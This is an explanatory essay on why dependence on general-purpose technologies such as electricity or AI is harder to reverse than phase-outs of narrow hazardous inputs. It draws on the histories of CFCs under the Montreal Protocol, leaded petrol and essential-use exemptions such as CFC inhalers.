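# Reversing dependence on a general-purpose technology compared with phasing out a single hazardous product

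## What a general-purpose technology is and what reversing dependence means

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of an economy use as an input, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to make further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Governments have removed some harmful products almost completely, but they have had far less success in withdrawing from general-purpose technologies. The reasons are relevant to whether a society that depends on artificial intelligence (AI) could later stop depending on it, which has become a practical question.

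The history of petrol shows the difference between phasing out a hazardous product and reversing dependence on a general-purpose technology. In 1922 refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop it igniting too early in the engine, and by the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained lead. The last filling stations to sell leaded petrol, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021, but cars went on burning petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which led the final campaign against the additive, expected in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) that 1.2 billion more vehicles would take to the roads in the coming decades, many of them running on fossil fuel. *As World Celebrates End of Leaded Petrol* (Cullinan, 2021) reported that UNEP also presented the campaign as a lesson for phasing out fossil fuel. The comparison needs some care because lead was only an additive,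 whereas phasing out fossil fuel means replacing the fuel itself.

### The three criteria

In the standard account, *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg start from a generic function, one that a great many products and production processes need. The steam engine provided continuous rotary motion, a function the electric motor later took over. They then give three criteria for a general-purpose technology, and the motor illustrates each.

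Pervasiveness means that a wide range of sectors use the technology as an input. This is hard to predict. Sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand, and few people would have expected a rotating shaft to do them. Electric motors went from under 5% of installed horsepower in US manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century to over 80% by 1930. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, split the figures into 15 manufacturing sectors, from textiles to primary metals, and found that electricity had spread through all of them in much the same way.

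Scope for improvement means that the technology keeps getting cheaper or better at its generic function, which makes it more pervasive. Over the same three decades, the price of electric power fell steadily and motors became more efficient, so uses that had been uneconomical at the old price became worthwhile.

Innovational complementarities arise when an advance in the technology makes it more profitable for its users to innovate, and their innovations in turn make further advances in the technology more worthwhile. A steam-powered factory carried power from its engine along shafts and belts, so its owner had to put the machines where the belts could reach. Small separate electric motors let engineers arrange machines in whatever order suited the work. This redesign was slow, but its gains went well beyond the saving on power.

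Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were explaining growth rather than withdrawal, but their argument can be applied to both. Of the three criteria, complementarity probably does most to make a general-purpose technology hard to remove. For example, a factory designed around separate motors has a different layout from one that ran on steam. Removing the motors would make that layout unworkable, along with whatever the firm and its customers have since built on it.

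A technology can be widespread without being general-purpose. Nearly every building has light bulbs, but a bulb does only one job. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a one-off invention. Its adoption raised output per hour to a new level but had no lasting effect on the rate of growth.

### A scale with two ends

Jovanovic and Rousseau note that most technologies have each of the three traits to some extent, so a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in degree. It sits at one end of a scale. At the other end is the narrow input, a substance or component that does one or a few definable jobs inside a larger product or system. Tetraethyl lead is a very clear example. The world used enormous quantities of it, but for one job, stopping engines from knocking. The number of different jobs a technology does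 is a better guide to its place on the scale than the volume used.

Asbestos falls somewhere in between. Builders and manufacturers put it into pipe insulation, roofing cement, brake linings and fireproof cloth. No single replacement would work for all of these uses, but most relied on the same few properties: heat resistance and strong fibres. Plastics are closer to a general-purpose technology. They go into packaging, pipes, clothing, syringes and car parts, and designers keep shaping new products around them, which begins to look like complementarity. Replacing plastics would require a different substitute for each use, and some uses may have no good substitute.

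Chemical regulation offers a similar contrast. According to *Environmental fate of chemicals in societal use*, substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, were available at similar cost, and refrigerator makers could adapt to them fairly easily. The paper describes PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting industrial chemicals, as the hardest to tackle of all the substances under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants because of their versatility.

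AI looks like a general-purpose technology on all three criteria, though its use is still uneven. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI qualifies, and the OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* largely agrees. Improvement is the easiest criterion to show. A $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) in 2007 and a $299 one delivered 15.1 in 2024, equivalent to a price fall of 24% a year. Complementary inventions are also easy to find, such as the coding agents to which programmers now hand over debugging and testing.

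Estimates of how pervasive AI is vary with who is surveyed. A US Census Bureau survey found that about 17% of firms were using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025 from a sample weighted towards large corporations. The polling firm Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. The daily figure probably matters more for dependence, because a firm can drop a tool that its staff open once a month without changing anything else.

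### Substitution, relinquishment and the size of what goes

Reversal here means a lasting fall in the use of a technology towards zero. It can happen by substitution, where something else takes over the function and users keep the service, or by relinquishment, where users give up some or all of the service. If a town closes its centre to cars, for example, people might make some trips by tram instead (substitution) and stop making others (relinquishment).

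Real cases often mix the two. When the European Union began to phase out the incandescent light bulb in 2009, some people stockpiled the old bulbs because they liked the quality of the light (Peter Stegmaier in *Technologies in Decline*, edited by Koretsky et al., 2023). The phase-out was a substitution, since homes stayed lit, but those users felt they had lost something.

The distinction also explains why general-purpose technologies can go away. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect each one to be replaced eventually, once improving it brings diminishing returns and a scientific breakthrough makes something new possible. This happened to steam in American factories, where Jovanovic and Rousseau put its whole rise and fall at 50 to 60 years. But factories dropped steam because a better source of rotary motion had arrived, and they went on using rotary motion. This example is little help to anyone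 who wants to withdraw from a technology while it is still the best one available.

Phase-outs also differ in how much they remove. Taking lead out of petrol left cars, filling stations and roads in place, whereas taking petrol out of transport would affect all of them. In the same volume, Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom define a phase-out as a policy that deliberately and gradually ends a technology, substance, process or practice. They reviewed 868 publications on the subject to see what people expect phase-outs to achieve. Some authors want to replace an undesirable element with a substitute that does the same job. Others want to signal a long-term direction to investors, or to transform a whole system such as a fossil-fuel industry.

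They found only the swap in the literature on ozone-depleting substances. The larger ambitions appeared in work on health and climate, such as studies of coal. They coded only titles, abstracts and keywords, and they warn against reading too much into the counts, but one would expect this pattern if the best-known success was the removal of components.

Whether something is a component or a system depends on where one draws the boundary. A CFC is a component of a refrigerator, which is itself a component of the food supply. A more useful test is what else must change when a product or technology is removed.

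### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The best-known argument for why dependence on a technology gets harder to reverse with time comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but nobody could foresee air pollution or lead in petrol, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. By the time these harms were obvious, the car had become very difficult to change.

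Collingridge called this hardening "entrenchment" and attributed it to interdependence, because other technologies develop around the established one and changing it means changing them too. His measure of the result was control cost, the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. A decision is corrigible, or easy to correct, when people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply and its consequences are small and quick to undo.

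*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the warning signs that Collingridge looked for in cases such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle, in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand then grows as forecast, so dependence builds up without anyone having chosen it.

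Collingridge advised keeping options open and, where the cost of a mistake is unknown, preferring technologies with low fixed costs. Croy raises what seems a good objection. Corrigibility costs money, so someone has to decide how much to spend on it, but in 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring a pollution problem that no one had imagined. The advice is therefore hardest to apply early in a technology's development, when it is meant to be used. Croy recommends only that developers always keep some corrigible options among those they pursue. Genus and Stirling report another complaint, that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate things, and add that he never says how to decide who counts as affected.

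Lead doesn't fit the dilemma well. Rinscheid and his co-authors note that scientists knew of its health dangers in the 1920s, about as soon as it went on sale, but the phase-outs began only after stronger evidence had accumulated in the 1970s. Ignorance can therefore explain only part of the delay.

### Parson's reply

Edward Parson, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that the tension is real but argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that it is often milder than Collingridge suggested. A new technology may do harm in familiar ways. Exhaust fumes, waste and energy use are flows of material and energy that regulators know how to measure, and innovation does not change the set of chemical elements. Parson says most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years involved familiar harms like these. Control came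 late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but it largely caught up.

Parson finds two more kinds of risk that societies have handled fairly well. Nuclear power and civil aviation are complex systems whose failures are hard to predict, but a small number of competent organisations run them and have built in many layers of precaution. Hazardous scientific research, such as early work on recombinant DNA, depends on public funding and close-knit groups of scientists, so a moratorium can hold. He admits that in such cases it is hard to tell good management from luck.

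The other cases are harder for different reasons. Sometimes scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. Parson puts CFCs in this group, though their removal looks easier now than it did at the time. With smartphones, the risk depends mostly on how people choose to behave. Some technologies, among which Parson lists AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, are so diffuse that a single name covers many unrelated activities. Rules based on the name tend to cover the wrong activities or miss the right ones, and small technical changes can evade them, as happened with attempts to ban cloning.

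This argument is persuasive about managing risks, but managing a technology's risks usually means keeping the technology, as with cleaner cars. Carbon dioxide shows the argument's limit. Its emissions are measurable and come from known sources, and Parson notes that scientists have understood the basic mechanism of warming for more than a century, yet control did not follow. He blames interests opposed to controls for manufacturing doubt. That is surely part of the reason, but the amount of activity that runs on fossil fuel must be part of it too.

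### Four measures

Collingridge's control cost is a useful idea that is hard to observe directly. Four more concrete measures stand in for much of it when one compares cases:

- **Breadth of use** is the number of different jobs the technology does, and in how many sectors.
- **The performance gap** is the extra cost or lost quality of doing a job with the best available alternative.
- **Equipment lifetime** sets how long people must wait if they replace machines and buildings only as these wear out.
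- **Surviving skills** are the abilities that people still have, and still practise, to do the work some other way.

The four need not move together. Light bulbs were in almost every building, and the replacement fitted the same socket.

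## How CFCs and leaded petrol were phased out

CFCs are stable, non-flammable and barely toxic, and over several decades manufacturers came to use them mainly for cooling, blowing foam, cleaning and propelling sprays. Expert panels under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, worked out how much went to each use. According to UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), refrigeration and air conditioning took 25% of world consumption, foams another 25% and solvents about 16%. Aerosol sprays accounted for most of the remaining third.

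CFCs were useful because they are stable, but this stability also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont was the largest. North America, Europe and Japan used about 80% of the chemicals the treaty controlled, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the market.

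### What replaced CFCs in each use

CFCs were phased out of aerosols first, and consumers began the change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer and called for a boycott of sprays that contained them. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025) report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that the boycott was so successful that manufacturers brought in replacements before seven governments, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, banned or restricted sales. Andersen co-chaired the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, so this is partly a participant's account. The replacements were simple: hydrocarbon propellants such as butane, pump sprays, and sticks or roll-ons. By 1989 only some medical products, such as inhalers, and a few minor uses still lacked an alternative.

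Total CFC emissions held steady from 1975 to 1984 because producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, including CFC-113 for the electronics and aerospace industries. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987. A product with a narrow range of uses can evidently gain new ones for as long as someone profits from selling it.

CFCs turned out to have many alternatives in those new solvent uses. Electronics firms used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering. The panels found no single substitute for it but many partial ones: water, alcohols, terpenes (solvents from plants) and "no-clean" methods that leave nothing to wash off. Some cleaned at least as well as CFC-113. Cleaning was also a tiny part of a product's cost, so even a more expensive method hardly affected the price.

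CFC gas made the bubbles in foams. Makers of flexible foam, the kind in cushions, could switch early. Replacing CFCs in rigid insulating foam was harder because the gas trapped inside it also slows heat flow. Manufacturers relied at first on HCFCs, relatives of CFCs that mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere and so do much less damage to ozone. Many later moved to hydrocarbons such as pentane. Builders could also choose other insulating materials at similar cost, though these were thicker and required some redesign.

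Refrigeration was the slowest use of CFCs to change. Engineers design each sealed machine around the properties of its refrigerant, so a new refrigerant usually needs a new design. Makers of refrigerators and car air conditioners largely switched to HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, but machines already in use kept their CFCs and needed servicing for years. Household refrigerators, probably the use most people associate with CFCs, accounted for only 1% of world consumption.

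The panels expected HCFCs to take at most 30% of the old CFC market by 2000 and HFCs another 10%. Different products and processes would meet the remaining 60% of demand. So even for a single family of chemicals, replacement meant many separate changes, most of which didn't involve a similar chemical.

HFCs, however, are strong greenhouse gases. Andersen and colleagues cite a projection that, without controls, they would have added up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the same treaty.

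### The schedule and the fund

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each controlled substance a country may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Because the limits apply to national totals, governments did not have to rule on thousands of separate uses. As supplies shrank, prices rose, which gave firms with cheap alternatives a reason to switch first.

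Under the modest original schedule, developed countries were to hold CFC consumption at its 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998. But UNEP warned in its 1989 synthesis that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double even if every country complied. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996.

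The Montreal Protocol gave some developing countries ten more years to meet its original controls and let their use of CFCs grow in the meantime. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol and the Green Economy* (2014) defines this group as developing countries that used and produced less than 0.3 kg of ozone-depleting substances per person a year. Under later amendments, these countries had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

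UNEP's synthesis advised developing countries against using the delay to build their own CFC factories. The owners might not recover their investment before the deadline, and plants in rich countries would have cheap CFCs to spare as their home markets closed.

In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in developing ones. The panels had argued for such help because the new technologies often saved money in the long run but needed capital at the start, and indebted countries had little. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* lists this money, technical advice and free trade in the controlled goods as attractions of membership. Every country had ratified the treaty by 2009.

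### What forecasters expected CFC controls to cost

The 1989 synthesis projected that the first 50% cut would cost little or nothing, since it would come mostly from aerosols, flexible foams and less wasteful use of solvents. Cost estimates for the remaining cuts varied widely. The new refrigerants and foaming agents would at first cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and a transition in much less than ten years would force firms to scrap working equipment. The panels said their figures might be too high because alternatives were developing so fast.

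The evidence from CFCs, often cited as proof that forecasts exaggerate the cost of regulation, is mixed. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared US forecasts of marginal cost, the cost of eliminating one more unit, with estimates drawn from later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main foaming agents and refrigerants, but slightly too low for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low. Forecasters may have overcorrected once substitutes looked likely.

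Costs in poorer countries also moved in both directions. *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* (2015) uses records of individual conversion projects that account for about 85%, by weight, of the substances phased out in 145 low-income countries. The average cost of eliminating a unit of these substances fell at first and later rose, as one would expect if firms learned from the early projects but left the difficult ones until last.

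The Multilateral Fund's total cost was still small for what it achieved. IGSD, an environmental group that campaigns for the treaty, estimates in *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) that the cost would be less than $0.10 a tonne if all of it were attributed to climate protection and none to protecting the ozone layer. The group expects the ozone layer to recover by 2066.

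### What lead did in petrol

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. If part of the mixture ignites on its own, the engine knocks, which wastes power and can damage the pistons. Higher compression gives more power from the same fuel but makes knock more likely, so more efficient engines needed fuel that resisted it.

The octane number measures that resistance. Testers compare a fuel with a blend of two pure hydrocarbons: iso-octane, which resists knock well, and heptane, which knocks easily. A fuel that performs like a blend with 90% iso-octane scores 90. Petrol distilled straight from crude oil typically scores only 60 to 75, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s 1999 *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*. About a gram of lead per litre could raise that score to around 85.

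Heptane and iso-octane are both simple hydrocarbons, but heptane's carbon atoms form a straight chain, while iso-octane's form a branched one. Refiners can therefore raise octane without lead by changing the shape of the molecules. Isomerisation turns straight chains into branched ones, reforming turns them into rings, and alkylation joins small molecules into larger branched ones. Refiners can also blend in other high-octane liquids, such as ethanol or MTBE, which later became notorious for polluting groundwater.

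American refiners did all of these things. Newell and Rogers (2003) report in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that, in the final phase, isomerisation supplied around 40% of the octane that lead had provided, and additives such as MTBE about a third. Alkylation, reforming and catalytic cracking made up most of the rest. Refiners had to invest in new equipment, and by 1986 they had announced almost 200,000 barrels a day of new isomerisation capacity, according to *Lead, vapor pressure reductions alter domestic refining and gas processing operations*. But this equipment went into conventional refineries, of which the country had only about 250, and drivers mostly kept their cars as they were.

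The switch to unleaded petrol caused some worry about older engines, because lead cushioned the seats on which the exhaust valves close. Laboratory tests showed that hard driving on unleaded fuel could wear these seats away. But when the US Army moved trucks, motorcycles and generators to unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s, it detected no increase in valve trouble.

### Why catalytic converters came first

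American filling stations began selling unleaded petrol because cars with catalytic converters needed it, a reason that had little to do with lead poisoning. Car makers fitted the converters from the 1975 model year to meet new limits on smog-forming exhaust gases, and lead coats the catalyst and ruins it. The EPA required filling stations to stock unleaded petrol and required the new cars to have a filler opening that accepted only an unleaded nozzle.

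From then on, each old car scrapped reduced demand for leaded petrol. EPA also set limits on lead for health reasons, but repeatedly postponed them until 1979. An *Oil & Gas Journal* article, *Lead stepdown threatens '77 U. S. gasoline crunch*, had warned that the planned limits would sharply reduce petrol production. Because of the delay, nobody tested that forecast on its original timetable. Newell and Rogers attribute about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refiners. Most of the rest presumably came from drivers replacing old cars.

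Replacing old cars reduced lead use more slowly than EPA had hoped, because some drivers put leaded petrol in cars that should have run on unleaded. Leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper at the pump, although the difference in production cost was under two cents. In a 1983 survey, about 15.5% of the vehicles that should have run on unleaded contained leaded fuel. By March 1985 the agency expected lead use in 1988 to be 67% higher than it had forecast three years earlier. EPA (1985) announced the new forecast along with a stricter limit, which lowered the maximum from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986.

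Two features of the rules made this abrupt cut easier. Refiners who used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the unused amount to others, and from 1985 they could also save it for later. Newell and Rogers conclude that each feature saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The trading attracted about 600 businesses that diluted leaded petrol with alcohol to earn credits, and their error-ridden reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system.

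### Costs and benefits of the American phase-down

EPA's economists justified the 1985 decision with an unusually full set of figures. The table shows their projections for 1986, the first full year, from *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985).

| Effect of the 0.1 gram limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Benefit: children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
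| Benefit: lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Benefit: less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Benefit: cheaper vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Benefit: better fuel economy | 187 |
| Cost: more expensive refining | 608 |

Most of the total benefit comes from lower blood pressure, but EPA left this out of the decision because the evidence was new and other scientists had not had time to examine it. Without it, benefits still exceeded costs by about $1.3 billion. The estimate for children was also cautious. It covered only those whose blood lead would otherwise have passed the official threshold, about 172,000 in 1986, and put no value on lasting damage to them.

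Lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, and the expected saving on repairs alone was greater than the cost of refining petrol without lead. The performance gap was therefore negative for the country as a whole, but drivers at the pump saw only the seven-cent price difference. Schwartz and colleagues described lead as a classic externality, a cost that falls mostly on people other than the buyer.

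These were forecasts by the agency that wanted the rule, but later experience elsewhere supports them. EPA's 1999 guide estimated that high-octane petrol cost an extra half a cent to two cents a litre without lead, less than the saving on maintenance. It also cites a 1993 study for Mexico that estimated costs of $717 million, including catalytic converters for new cars, and benefits of about $1.74 billion. Mexico finished its phase-out at the end of 1997. The complete US ban took effect in 1996, when petrol contained hardly any lead.

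### From 117 countries to none

In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol. The United States, China and India had already given it up (Kannampilly, 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*), but it was still on sale throughout Africa. That year UNEP helped found a partnership of governments, campaigners and oil companies to finish the phase-out. The partnership eventually supported 86 countries, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*.

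The UNEP partnership paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerous levels of lead in children. It also published a study to counter the belief that unleaded petrol would ruin engines. Oil engineers helped African refineries convert, and where local refiners refused, UNEP staff urged governments to import unleaded petrol. All of sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006. Most of the Asia-Pacific region had done so by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

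The remaining countries took much longer, and Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyl lead, bribed officials to keep its customers. It pleaded guilty in 2010. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of foreign bribery cases, Innospec had paid about $6.3 million to officials in Iraq and Indonesia, and promised another $2.9 million, to win contracts worth about $177 million. The US Department of Justice reported that some of the money went to stop Iraqi refineries from approving a competing additive.

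Algeria was the last country to switch from leaded petrol. Its state oil company, Sonatrach, stopped making it in September 2020 and spent the ten months before sales ended cleaning its tanks and distribution network. Innospec kept producing lead for aviation fuel. A UNEP-commissioned study estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### How easy were they?

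Both phase-outs were technically straightforward, but phasing out lead was politically difficult. In October 1924 five workers died within a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead. Others hallucinated winged insects and had to be put in straitjackets. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and Kovarik (2005) reconstructs in *Ethyl* how the fuel survived.

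The Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil, produced the lead additive. At a federal conference in May 1925, executives from the two parent companies argued that nothing else could do the job. But Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory that discovered the additive, had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were already known to reduce knock. A few months after the conference, the head of Standard Oil told a colleague that benzene blends performed as well as leaded petrol or better. In January 1926 a committee of medical experts found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and asked for the research to continue.

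For the next four decades, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, who was both a professor and Ethyl's medical director. He held that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold, and doctors used his threshold until 1980. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, challenged this view after finding lead contamination everywhere he looked while trying to date the Earth. In 1965 he published evidence that the atmosphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He lost his research funding and nearly lost his job.

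Kovarik makes a convincing case that alternatives existed, but it is harder to say whether they were as cheap. A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, while alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel. In 1999, EPA's guide still described lead as the cheapest way for a refiner to raise octane. The companies were probably defending a real saving, one that looked large only because they did not pay for the harm lead caused.

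Phasing out CFCs took 36 years from Molina and Rowland's warning to the final deadline in developing countries. Phasing out leaded petrol took 97 years from the deaths in New Jersey, even though lead had fewer uses and better-known alternatives. This may be partly because of who would sell the replacements. By 1989 several large chemical companies were already building plants to make HFCs and HCFCs, so a CFC ban would also create a market for them. Ethyl and its successors could not expect to gain in the same way, because refineries would supply the octane. In the early 1980s most of the refining industry wanted EPA to drop its lead limits. Some large refiners that had already invested in new equipment then saw that they would gain an advantage if EPA kept the limits and ended the exemptions for their smaller rivals.

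### What the two cases share

CFCs and leaded petrol came from few producers, so governments could control them by counting tonnes at the factory or refinery instead of policing hundreds of millions of users. By contrast, when compliance with the catalytic converter rules depended on individual drivers, about one in six cheated. But having few producers also helped leaded petrol last, because a handful of companies with a common interest could pay for scientific research and, much later, bribes.

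The functions of lead and CFCs were also easy to define. Lead raised petrol's octane rating, so a refiner who reached the required rating without it had fully replaced what lead did. CFCs had several uses, but engineers could specify what each one required and work on it separately, as the treaty's technical committees did for refrigeration, foams, solvents and aerosols.

Finally, both phase-outs were substitutions, so people went on driving, refrigerating food and using deodorant. The disruption fell mainly on refineries and factories, which had engineers to handle it and, in poorer countries, often outside funding. Consumers had to adapt to little more than different aerosol cans, narrower fuel nozzles and, eventually, a new refrigerator or car that they would have bought anyway.

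## Exemptions for uses that had no good substitute

When developed countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes in 1996, a few uses, most importantly asthma inhalers, still had no good replacement. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had anticipated this and agreed in 1992, in Decision IV/25, how to decide which uses could continue. Their test has since become a model for exemptions from other chemical bans.

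### The essential-use test

Under Decision IV/25, a use of a banned substance is essential only if it meets two conditions. It must be necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society (encompassing cultural and intellectual aspects)". There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Keeping food cold is surely critical to society, but a new CFC refrigerator would have failed the second condition because other refrigerants worked.

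Even for an essential use, the parties could permit new production only if users had taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks were too small. The last condition mattered because the ban applied to production and trade, so people could keep using whatever companies had made before the deadline. When production of halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, ended in 1994, the parties approved no new supplies for that year, partly because existing stocks were sufficient.

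UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) sets out the procedure. A company applied to its own government, which decided whether to nominate the use. Nominations had to reach the treaty's secretariat by 31 January. A committee of technical experts checked each one against the criteria, and by the end of April the panel above it reported whether it could recommend the exemption. All the parties then decided at their annual meeting. An approval covered a fixed quantity of one substance for a fixed period, and any approval for longer than a year came up for annual review. The company still had to find a willing supplier, because the treaty allowed production but did not require anyone to produce the substance.

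An exemption lapsed unless a government asked for it again and the other parties agreed. The parties also told the panel to identify uses that no longer qualified, according to UNEP's record of the 1992 meeting.

### CFC inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a small can that releases a measured puff of medicine, using pressure that CFCs once supplied. Manufacturers worldwide used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to fill some 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each. That was only around 1% of the world's annual CFC use in the mid-1980s.

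CFCs were harder to replace in inhalers than in deodorants because patients breathe the propellant into their lungs. Drug companies had to find a propellant that was safe to inhale, reformulate each medicine to work with it and win approval from health regulators. Most chose HFCs. The whole process took years, and a company whose old product still sold well had little reason to hurry.

The parties tightened the exemption in stages. In 2000 they decided that any CFC inhaler approved after the end of that year would not count as essential unless the product itself passed the test. They defined a product by its brand or company, active ingredient and strength, so a company couldn't bring in a new version under an old approval. In 2003 they decided that a developed country would get no more CFCs for any inhaler after the 2005 meeting began unless it had submitted a plan with a specific date for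 ending its requests for CFCs for salbutamol inhalers. Salbutamol, which Americans call albuterol, is a common asthma drug. In 2004 the parties asked governments to take manufacturers' stocks into account and aim for no more than a year's supply.

American allowances then fell quickly. The United States allotted 1,820 tonnes of CFCs to inhaler makers in 2005, 1,002 in 2006, 167 in 2007, 27 in 2008 and 63 in 2009. The 2009 allowance would fill about three million inhalers. These allowances covered only new CFCs, and companies were also using up their stocks, so patients probably switched more slowly than the allowances fell. The US Food and Drug Administration barred sales of CFC albuterol inhalers after 2008.

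Patients paid more after the change because the old albuterol inhalers were cheap generics, while the HFC versions were branded products under patent. *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban* (Jena, Ho and colleagues, 2015) used insurance records to track the average out-of-pocket cost per prescription, which rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, then fell to $21 by the end of 2010. Higher prices reduced use slightly, and the study found no significant effect on hospital admissions for asthma. But everyone in the sample had private insurance, so the study can't show what happened to people who paid the full price themselves.

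An alternative can evidently be good enough to end an exemption and still leave users worse off. In this case, the medicine worked as before, and the loss was mostly financial.

Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing CFCs, so their exemptions started later. At their 2013 meeting, the parties were still considering requests for 2014, and the last inhaler uses ended around 2016. In the United States, alternatives that do not harm the ozone layer have replaced CFCs in all the former essential uses, according to EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*. American law still allows new exemptions for uses that pass the test.

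### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting substance, is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers injected it into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries, and exporters use it to fumigate timber and other goods. The parties agreed to phase it out by 2005 in developed countries and by 2015 in developing ones, but allowed two exemptions that worked very differently.

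The exemption for critical uses resembled the one for inhalers in that governments applied for a fixed amount and experts reviewed the request. But the standard was looser, because a use could qualify if losing the gas would cause a "significant market disruption", even without a threat to health or safety. The United States obtained an exemption for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. American growers kept the last of these allowances until the end of 2016.

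Methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which stops pests from travelling with traded goods, is exempt without an application or committee approval. Article 2H of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) excludes these amounts from the national totals that the treaty limits, and the exemption has no cap or expiry date. In 2013, eight years after the deadline for developed countries, the treaty's executive secretary still listed both kinds of methyl bromide exemption among the remaining challenges, according to UNEP's report of that year's meeting.

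There is a reasonable case for exempting quarantine fumigation, because an importing country may require it and an invasive pest could do far more damage than the gas. But the exemption also removed most of the pressure to look for a substitute.

### Leaded aviation fuel

Lead remains in the fuel of small piston-engined aircraft decades after it was removed from American petrol. The usual fuel is 100LL (100-octane low-lead). According to Liu's *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel*, many aircraft engines needed more octane than refiners could easily provide without lead, and general aviation is now the largest user of leaded transport fuel in the United States. About 16,000 aircraft in Europe and more than 100,000 elsewhere need 100-octane fuel, according to Aeromarkt's *Uncertain future of Avgas 100LL*.

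Drivers could try unleaded petrol without great danger, but an engine failure is much more dangerous in flight, so regulators want evidence that a replacement for leaded aviation fuel is safe across a large and varied fleet. The *Draft Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan* from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, begins with a phase for authorising and comparing candidate fuels, such as G100UL from GAMI and UL100E from LyondellBasell and VP Racing. A national transition follows, and Alaska, where many communities depend on small aircraft, comes last.

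A 2024 act of Congress generally requires airports that sold the leaded fuel 100LL in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an authorised unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. The requirement is meant to keep pilots from being stranded or using the wrong fuel while unleaded fuels cannot yet fully replace 100LL.

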